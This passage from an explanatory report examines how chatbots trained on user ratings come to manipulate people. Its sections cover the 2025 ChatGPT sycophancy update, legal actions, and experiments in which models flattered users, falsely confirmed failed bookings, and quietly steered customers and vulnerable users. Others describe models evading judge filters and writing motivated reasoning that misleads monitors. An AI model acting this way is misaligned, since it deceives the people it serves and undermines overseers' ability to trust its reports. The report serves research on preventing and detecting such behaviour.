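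HH is the strongest evidence against relying on return visits, because it also won on daily returns. A company that had ignored the thumbs data and chosen by daily returns alone would have released the same version. In its first post, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that a longer view would have caught the problem. A measure taken over months might have done so, as might a survey asking people whether the advice had helped. OpenAI's phrase "long-term user satisfaction" could mean either of these, or just retention.

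### The claims in court

Several legal cases now concern these decisions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February order coordinating twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Florida sued OpenAI the same month.

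Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The states present some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Texas has also sued, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI responded to the eight suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

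The complaints are allegations and do not establish what the thumbs reward did. The subpoena could produce more useful evidence if it uncovers the A/B results for HH or internal comparisons of differently trained versions.

The states accuse OpenAI of engineering an agreeable chatbot to win people's trust, whereas emergent manipulation requires no such plan. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI wanted high return rates and told its model not to flatter people, but then released a version that flattered them.

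### Was it manipulation?

Incentive is the easiest to establish of Carroll and colleagues' four criteria for manipulation. OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which users sometimes give because the model agrees with them, and also used user approval to help decide which version to release.

It is uncertain whether HH flattered users intentionally. Retraining it with users who penalize unearned praise, as in the test suggested earlier for the booking assistant, would help show whether its flattery depended on its effect on users. HH may instead have learned a general habit of enthusiasm, much as Meta's chatbot said goodbye to people who had just arrived. Its praise for the soggy cereal cafe looks more like such a habit than a tactic.

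The update's flattery was more covert for some users than for others. People who mocked the update on X could see the flattery, while someone who believed that ChatGPT had recognized a genuine mathematical discovery could not. Neither group knew that other users' ratings had helped shape the praise. The harm also varied, and for most people the flattery was only irritating for a weekend. The serious cases involve far greater harm, but their link to this training remains unproven.

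The update is therefore strong evidence that user approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic against its developer's stated wishes. It is weaker evidence of emergent manipulation, because no one has shown that HH's flattery worked by misleading people rather than by pleasing them. That distinction may not have mattered much for the user who had stopped taking medication, since a reply that sounds proud of the decision can do harm whether the model learned it as a tactic or just as a tone.

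## Can safety training, filtering or better rewards prevent it?

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data and filtering their chatbots' training examples. Neither reliably prevented manipulation. Changing the reward is more promising in theory, but researchers have tested most proposals only in small simulations or not at all.

### Adding safety data

In each round of training, the researchers mixed in examples from one of two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF. Both contain pairs of replies with a judgment of which is better. The researchers used the preferred reply as a positive example and the other as a negative one. They hoped this would keep the chatbot from trying the most harmful replies.

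Harmful behavior fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But the chatbots scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that adding safety data had worked.

A likely reason for the failure is that the safety data and the user ratings come from different kinds of conversations. The chatbot learns from the safety data to refuse dangerous requests from strangers, and from the ratings to encourage a gambler who wants approval. A model that can tell these situations apart can learn both behaviors.

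Letting the chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying didn't solve the problem either. The reasoning almost never led it to avoid a harmful reply. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped inventing ticket details but still didn't mention the error.

### Filtering the training examples

An outsider can often see that a user has rewarded a bad reply. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations before each update, in four versions:

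- **Plain:** The judge had a general instruction to identify harmful behavior, and the researchers discarded the conversations it flagged.
- **Constitution:** The judge used a set of written principles instead.
- **Five-point:** The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded every conversation that scored above 2.
- **Negative training:** The researchers used the flagged conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them.

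Filtering often reduced harmful behavior and worked somewhat better than safety data. But no version was clearly best, and the advantages of the five-point scale and negative training were not additive when the researchers combined them.

For therapy talk and political questions, the judge filtered well, and the conversations that passed were much less problematic than the chatbot's average output. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently, even though it had trained only on borderline cases that the judge classified as harmless.

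An example with invented numbers suggests how this can happen. Suppose users prefer more encouraging replies, and the filter removes every reply that scores above 2 for encouragement. The best-rated replies that remain score just below 2, so training moves the chatbot's typical reply toward 2. Because its replies vary, about half exceed the limit once the typical reply reaches 2. The filter keeps those replies out of the training data but doesn't stop the chatbot from sending them to users. The negative examples probably make things worse, because the replies these users rate lowest are honest warnings. These warnings pass the filter because they are harmless, and training then makes them less likely.

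In booking assistance, the judge was well placed to catch deception. It could see the failed tool calls that customers could not, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to steer customers away from booking instead. The judge often missed this, perhaps because a nudge such as asking about the weather in New York can also be ordinary advice. It missed similar nudges in action advice. Customers may also find steering harder to notice than a false confirmation, since they would discover the missing booking at the airport but might never suspect that they had been talked out of a trip.

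A current model would probably catch more manipulation as a judge than GPT-4o-mini did. But training would still reinforce any tactic that raised ratings and got past the judge.

### Giving user feedback less weight

A company can also limit how much user feedback counts. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights on hearts, as in Meta's live test, effectively limited reward hacking.

The formula given earlier shows how much the weight on user feedback can matter. Suppose a manipulative reply earns one more point of user feedback than an honest one, and the two score equally on all other rewards. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the manipulative reply by about 20, while a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. If a reward for accuracy also takes away 0.2 points, the manipulative reply still becomes more common at a weight of 0.3 but becomes rarer at 0.1. A low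 weight can therefore prevent manipulation if another reward penalizes it, but otherwise only slows it down.

Meta added its rewards in fixed proportions, which lets a large gain in hearts make up for a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they left this for future work. Under this rule, a goodbye could earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a hello. The rule would probably stop visible tricks like the needless goodbyes, but a helpfulness model that can't check whether a booking exists may still give a false confirmation a high score. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly recommends giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with correcting the user, which also depends on recognizing the conflict.

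Shapira and colleagues worked out how large a correction would have to be. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. With β defined as before, the smallest sufficient penalty for a given prompt is:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average among its correcting replies. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage. If corrections have the higher average, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinarily trained one, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward.

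They did not test the penalty in training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly, through what they emphasize or leave out. Training could also lead a model to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as the booking assistant exploited the judge's.

### Waiting for the consequences

Users often rate advice before they can know whether it was good, so a company could ask for ratings later. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Han and colleagues want to explore retention and trust as signals. But real consequences can take months to appear, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*.

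In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a simulated shopper on three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them. In ordinary training, the shopper judges the chatbot right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper judges it only after deciding what to buy and finding out whether the product meets their requirement. The researchers also measured the real benefit to the shopper, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best deal scored 1.

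With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did. With hindsight training, satisfaction and real benefit both rose, and the chatbot said that no product met the requirement. An online study with human participants also found that hindsight training improved both measures.

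The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A sales pitch can change what a shopper expects from a television, but it can't change the television's resolution. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them as long as its messages can't influence the simulation.

A customer who rated the booking assistant after arriving at the airport would give it a low rating if it had falsely confirmed the booking. But delayed feedback only helps if it comes late enough. In the action-advice experiment, the transplant patient skipped a dose, felt wonderful and then kept talking to the chatbot. A rating at that point would reflect how good the patient felt, but not any later harm from missing the dose.

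Hindsight also fails when the chatbot has changed the person looking back, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence that person, because the original preferences no longer count.

A company can also train a chatbot to maximize the total reward over many conversations, instead of asking for one late judgment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false confirmation earns an extra point today but loses 5 points next week, when the customer finds out and leaves. Discouraging a lonely user from calling a friend loses 1 point today, because it is unwelcome, but earns 0.1 points a day afterwards as the user becomes more dependent. When the following 30 days are counted too, the lie loses 4 points overall and the isolation gains 2, so the longer horizon removes the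 incentive to lie but creates one to isolate the user.

As a compromise, *MONA* (2025) proposes training only on immediate reward but including in that reward an overseer's judgment of where the action is likely to lead. The system then gains nothing by accepting a lower reward now to change the user and earn more reward later. But the overseer has to predict the consequences, and if the overseer is the user, a misleading reply can distort that prediction. Liang and colleagues tried to solve this problem.

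### Removing the incentive to change the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove a system's incentive to influence people without deciding which influence is good. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, as a person's political beliefs might be. The system is then trained only on the effects its actions have on reward without going through the delicate part.

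To do this, they estimate how the delicate state would have developed if the system had taken some default action ā, and call the result Z(ā). They then calculate the reward for a different action a as if the delicate state were still Z(ā). The system therefore tries to maximize U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the total reward. An action can still change the person, but that change no longer affects the reward.

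In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent values the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, because the objective removes its reason to push the person without giving it a reason to keep them in place.

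For the booking assistant, the default action could be an honest error message. A false confirmation would then get the rating that a customer who knew about the error would give it, so lying would not raise the rating.

This is hard to apply to chatbots more generally, because a chatbot helps people mostly by changing their beliefs. If the developer treated all beliefs as delicate, a correct answer to a question would earn no more reward than the default reply. The developer would have to decide which beliefs the chatbot may be rewarded for changing, which brings back much of the original problem.

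Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. They tried three estimates of how interests would otherwise develop: no change, the change under random recommendations, and a slight increase in each user's interest in their favorite topic. Carroll and colleagues also used the first two as "safe shifts". All three estimates slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

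The simulated users' interests still changed. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift even if it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting is also radicalizing, so a system designed only to interest the user would radicalize them anyway.

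I think this objection is especially serious for flattery. People enjoy flattery right away, so it can earn a good rating without changing what they want. If they gradually become dependent on it, the dependence is a side effect, which a path-specific objective would not prevent.

Carroll and colleagues object that ignoring a system's effect on preferences can itself lead to bad influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that keeps serving his original ambition will make him a poet and then keep him one, however unhappy he becomes. Serving the preferences he would have developed without the assistant doesn't help if he would have kept the ambition.

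### Training for honesty

A developer can also train directly for honest behavior. As mentioned earlier, one of the August 2026 experiments in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* made Llama-3.1-8B lie to customers less often. The table compares that run with the other attempts to make the model more honest, using its rate of lying under pressure from the company:

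| What the training favored | Method | Before | After | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gets what they are owed | Imitation | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| Customer gets what they are owed | Preference optimization | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Customer gets what they are owed | Online reinforcement learning | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
| No lie, according to a judge model | Imitation | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
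| No lie, according to a judge model | Preference optimization | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |

All five estimates point toward less lying, but only the first is clearly different from zero. In one test case from that run, the original model invented a store-credit rule to avoid refunding a customer's card, while the trained model issued the refund. The trained model still lied in two out of five cases overall, and the result for a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, was too uncertain to confirm the improvement.

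The examples in the successful run were selected using the system's record of what the customer received, which a persuasive message can't alter. A booking assistant could learn from a similar record of whether the booking exists. But no such record can show whether a chatbot gave a lonely person good advice. The experiment also didn't include a competing reward from customers, so it doesn't show whether the honesty would survive further training on their ratings.

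Training against sycophancy has produced larger improvements. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) split the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding unwarranted agreement and being factually correct. This reduced sycophancy in all five models trained this way. On SycophancyEval, a separate test, it reduced the effect of a suggested answer by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure. None of the five parts is a user's rating, so this experiment also doesn't show what would happen if ratings were added.

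*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can also make a model worse at changing its mind when it should. Mohsin and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring the model's answers to respond to evidence but not to social pressure. User feedback alone can't teach that distinction, since a user may be equally pleased when the model gives in to a good argument or a bad one.

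Removing user feedback from training would not remove all sycophancy. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every major stage of training and concluded that prevention should begin with the pretraining data and the example answers that models learn to imitate. Cleaner data would also help a company that trains on user feedback, because a model that rarely flatters at the start gives the training less flattery to reinforce. But a good starting model is not enough, because the therapy chatbots learned harmful replies that the original model hardly ever gave.

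### Does the law cover manipulation that nobody designed?

The EU's AI Act can cover emergent manipulation, but only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. Under the Commission's guidelines, these include techniques that a system learns in training, despite the word "purposefully". Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but this list doesn't include gullibility. In the US, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to disclose that the companion is an AI, at least where users might be misled, and to have a procedure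 for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires regular break reminders for users known to be minors. Neither law restricts training on user feedback, so a company could comply with both and still reward its chatbot for keeping users from logging off.

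## What kind of study could detect it?

None of these measures reliably prevents emergent manipulation, so developers also need a way to tell whether a model has learned it. Williams and colleagues tried several common tests on chatbots they already knew to be manipulative, and most of the tests did badly.

### How ordinary tests fared

The researchers ran two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. They expected these to detect the harm because the learned behavior usually carried over to new topics. But the scores often barely changed, and they changed least when few users were gameable. Adding safety data also made harmful chatbots look safer.

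Benchmark prompts seldom contain the cues that trigger the learned behavior. Some tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are unlikely to represent what the same model does when it has tools and a stream of real information to act on. The therapy chatbot called recommending drugs inexcusable and then recommended them to a dependent user, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to agents.

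The filtering experiments showed that judge models can detect overt harm but often miss subtle steering. Using them to test a finished chatbot also requires the kinds of conversations it was trained on, which usually only its developer has.

### Why the model's own reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer might hope to find manipulation there. Williams and colleagues gave a hidden scratchpad to a therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were gameable. They compared its reasoning about two versions of the same user, one with gullible traits and one without.

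The model's reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the notes about that user. The model was often willing to deceive people for their own supposed benefit, and it rarely stated a harmful aim without such an excuse. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Training has already made a certain reply likely, and the model writes reasons that lead to it, much as people find arguments for what they already want to do.

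A trace about deceiving a user is weak evidence of intent, because this chatbot learned its harmful replies without using a scratchpad. The written reasons can't explain how it acquired the behavior, and they may not describe how it produces the replies now. Williams and colleagues speculate that the chatbot carries over into its traces the justifications it has learned to give users. A trace full of concern for the user is equally weak evidence that the reply is harmless.

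In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found the same pattern in models that did reason during training. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for complying with harmful requests or, in other runs, for recommending a particular kind of choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. At test time, they gave the model written principles instructing it to do the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and a judge model rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated. In one trace, the model defended writing a racist essay because it would anger people and so help combat racism. The effect also appeared with the harmless choices about payoffs, so it doesn't depend on dangerous content.

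Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't match how the model reached its answer. A trace of motivated reasoning could be accurate and still mislead a reader, because the model was reasoning toward a fixed conclusion. As training went on, a small monitor model increasingly approved answers after reading the reasoning, even though it had flagged those answers when it saw them alone.

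Traces can still provide leads. In the therapy experiment, some seemed to show which traits had changed the chatbot's advice. A tester can check such a lead by changing the trait and seeing whether the advice changes.

### Testing checkpoints during training

To link manipulation to user feedback, researchers can save a checkpoint after each round of training, give every checkpoint the same prompts, and measure harm alongside reward. Williams and colleagues tracked their chatbots this way. In the booking task, they separately recorded how often the chatbot mentioned the error, lied about the booking, or nudged the customer not to book.

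Further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so a rise in harm during training only suggests that the user-feedback reward is the cause. The study also needs a second run that starts from the same model and leaves out that reward.

Keeping the prompts the same matters because a trend is hard to interpret when they change. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs or lead to judgments and actions that don't reflect the user's own values. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

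The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but the increase happened over several months. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems. Complaints about simple failures may also have become rarer as the models improved, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the data. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Running the old and new models on the same prompts would have controlled for changes in users, but not for the other differences between the models.

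### Changing one detail about the user

To test for targeting with paired users, a tester writes two conversations that are identical except for one trait of the user, as with the two versions of the restaurant owner Mateo, and compares the chatbot's replies. Anyone with access to the chatbot can do this, and the result is easy to interpret if the tester repeats each conversation often enough to rule out chance.

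Choosing the trait to test is difficult. One of the chatbots learned to target users whose favorite color was red, which few testers would think to try. A developer with the training data could search for details that predict approval of bad replies, then build pairs that differ in those details. Some targeting also appears only in longer conversations. When gameable and other users started out identical, the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded, so a pair of opening messages would not have revealed the targeting.

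### Reading the conversations that users liked

A developer can also examine which conversations its users already rate highly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in their sample with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher thumbs-up rates than average. The pattern held for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across subject areas.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't reflect their values. The low approval is probably because many of these users expressed regret. Someone who regrets sending a message that the chatbot wrote can give it a thumbs down, while someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed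 has no reason to do so.

These results suggest an incentive, but they don't show that Claude learned anything from it. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who want validation may also rate everything more generously. A stronger study would show similar users different replies to the same message and compare the ratings.

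The reviewers also need more information than the users had. A false booking confirmation looks like good service in the transcript, and only the record of the failed tool call shows that the booking was never made.

### Comparing versions on real users

Meta's live test of heart reactions is close to the design that could settle the question for a real product, because the versions it compared differed only in how heavily training weighted hearts. However, the published results don't include a measure of whether users got worse advice.

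Using the same design, a company could have judges rate a random sample of conversations for harm without knowing which version they are reading, and could ask users weeks later whether the advice had helped. If harm increased with the weight on user feedback, that weight would very likely be the cause.

An average over all users can hide manipulation that targets a small group. In a hypothetical example, 2% of users are gameable, and a new version raises the share of harmful conversations with them from 1% to 10%, while the share for everyone else stays at 1%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.18%, so a company would need to check about 52,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it checked only conversations with gameable users, it would need about 100 with each version.

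The company would have to identify these users from data collected before the test, because the versions being tested might change how people behave. For example, it could use past ratings to find people who tend to reward agreement with false claims.

### Best-of-n selection as a cheap probe

Training a large model twice to compare the results is expensive. Best-of-n selection, the method that Chai's app used to choose replies, is a cheaper alternative that doesn't change the model's weights. The researcher generates n replies, keeps the one that a reward model predicts users will like most, and measures how often the selected replies are harmful as n grows. If harm increases with n, selecting for predicted approval favors harmful replies.

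There is some evidence that best-of-n sampling resembles training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared it with reinforcement learning, using a second, "gold" reward model as the true standard. The predicted reward and the gold reward were related in a similar way under both methods, although reinforcement learning had to change the model more to get the same effect. Best-of-n sampling is still in use, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments with 8,192 replies per prompt.

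A researcher can use a single set of N scored replies to calculate the expected rate of harm at any n up to N. If the replies are ranked from lowest to highest score, the reply in position i is the best of a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected rate of harm is the sum of these probabilities for the harmful replies.

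The usual measure of how far selection moves the output from the starting model is the KL divergence introduced earlier. For best-of-n, it satisfies:

KL(πₙ‖π₀) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Here πₙ is the distribution of selected replies and π₀ is the starting model. At n = 64, the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

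The gap matters for rare behavior. In the earlier example, the manipulative reply appears once in 100,000 times and has a reward 1 higher than every other reply. Selecting the best of n replies can make any reply at most n times as common, so best-of-64 would produce this one at most 0.064% of the time. Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 raised it to 18%, which selection could match only with about 20,000 draws per prompt. Yet the trained model is only about 1.6 nats from the starting model, half the bound for best-of-64. A researcher who compared these two numbers might wrongly conclude that best-of-64 was the tougher test.

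If the starting model never produces a strategy, best-of-n sampling will not find it, however large n is, even though training can reach it in small steps. Repeating the probe on later checkpoints helps, but requires training those checkpoints first. A curve that rises with n is therefore a useful early warning, but a flat one provides little reassurance.

Sharma and colleagues ran this kind of probe on 360 synthetic prompts chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering replies, with 32 replies per prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting replies with a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. For comparison, the researchers also tried one selector that always chose a disempowering reply when it could and another that always avoided them.

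This reward model did not reliably discourage disempowerment. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings would be a more relevant test here, and the result doesn't show what would happen with one. The judge that classified the replies also sometimes labeled near-identical advice differently, and this noise could hide a small effect.

### How closely do simulated users match real ones?

Simulated users make many of these studies possible without exposing anyone to harm. Their value depends on whether they react to manipulation as people do, and work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that they do.

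*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behavior and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to be too polite and cooperative. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail as a rater, was especially generous in judging how human the assistant seemed and whether a customer would use it again. A study that used simulated users to measure retention could therefore produce badly wrong results.

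Simulated users can be unrealistic in ways other than being too agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

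The difference was largest when the assistant had endorsed a claim that a judge model considered false. The simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users, sometimes by correcting the opinion it was supposed to hold. A chatbot trained on the simulator's reactions would get less reward for agreeing with false beliefs than one trained on real users' reactions, so the experiment would understate the incentive for sycophancy. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users in how much a challenge changed their behavior, though they still pushed back too often overall. Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator separately.

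Simulated customers also respond differently from real ones to sales pressure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) draws on 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%. The mismatch was greatest in responses to pressure tactics, which a study of manipulation needs to capture accurately.

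Simulators also represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Switching to another simulator changed the success rate by up to 9 points. An experiment on targeting depends on how a small minority of users reacts, and a simulator that accurately predicts how the average user behaves may not do so for that minority.

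User simulators are improving. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write messages that a judge model could not distinguish from a particular user's. People shown a real chat message beside a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 57% of the time. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model of similar size beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten tests of simulating people. But a simulator can sound like a person without rewarding the replies that person would reward. Wang and colleagues also had to cap the judge's score during training because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the real users did.

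Researchers can still use simulators to show that a training method can produce manipulation, or to compare ways of preventing it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its own field, where simulations may help generate hypotheses but can't reliably estimate effect sizes. For emergent manipulation, the most useful check would be whether the gap between a simulator's ratings of flattering and honest replies is as large as the gap in real users' ratings. Volunteers could supply the human ratings on harmless topics.

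### Ethics and access

The most direct experiment would train a chatbot on the ratings of vulnerable people and see whether it learned to harm them, but no researcher should run it. Informed consent would not make it acceptable, since someone who trusts a chatbot completely is poorly placed to judge the risk. Researchers can instead recruit volunteers for low-stakes tasks, such as booking an imaginary trip, or score replies to old messages without sending them to anyone.

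A company that already trains on user feedback exposes its users to the risk whether or not anyone studies it, so measuring harm in its A/B tests adds little danger and could reveal a problem early. It should still decide in advance what level of harm would end the test, and keep people in crisis out of any version it suspects is worse.

Outsiders can do only part of this work. They can run paired-user tests through ordinary accounts and best-of-n sampling with public reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy. Developers own the checkpoints, rated conversations, tool records and reward weights, so the studies of real ratings at Meta and Anthropic came largely from the companies' own staff. Even inside Anthropic, privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow a user over time. They published their prompts and classification rules,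 which other companies could apply to their own data. To run the checkpoint and paired-user tests, an outside auditor would need a sample of the conversations used in training and two checkpoints, one trained with the user-feedback reward and one without, but would not need to contact any users.
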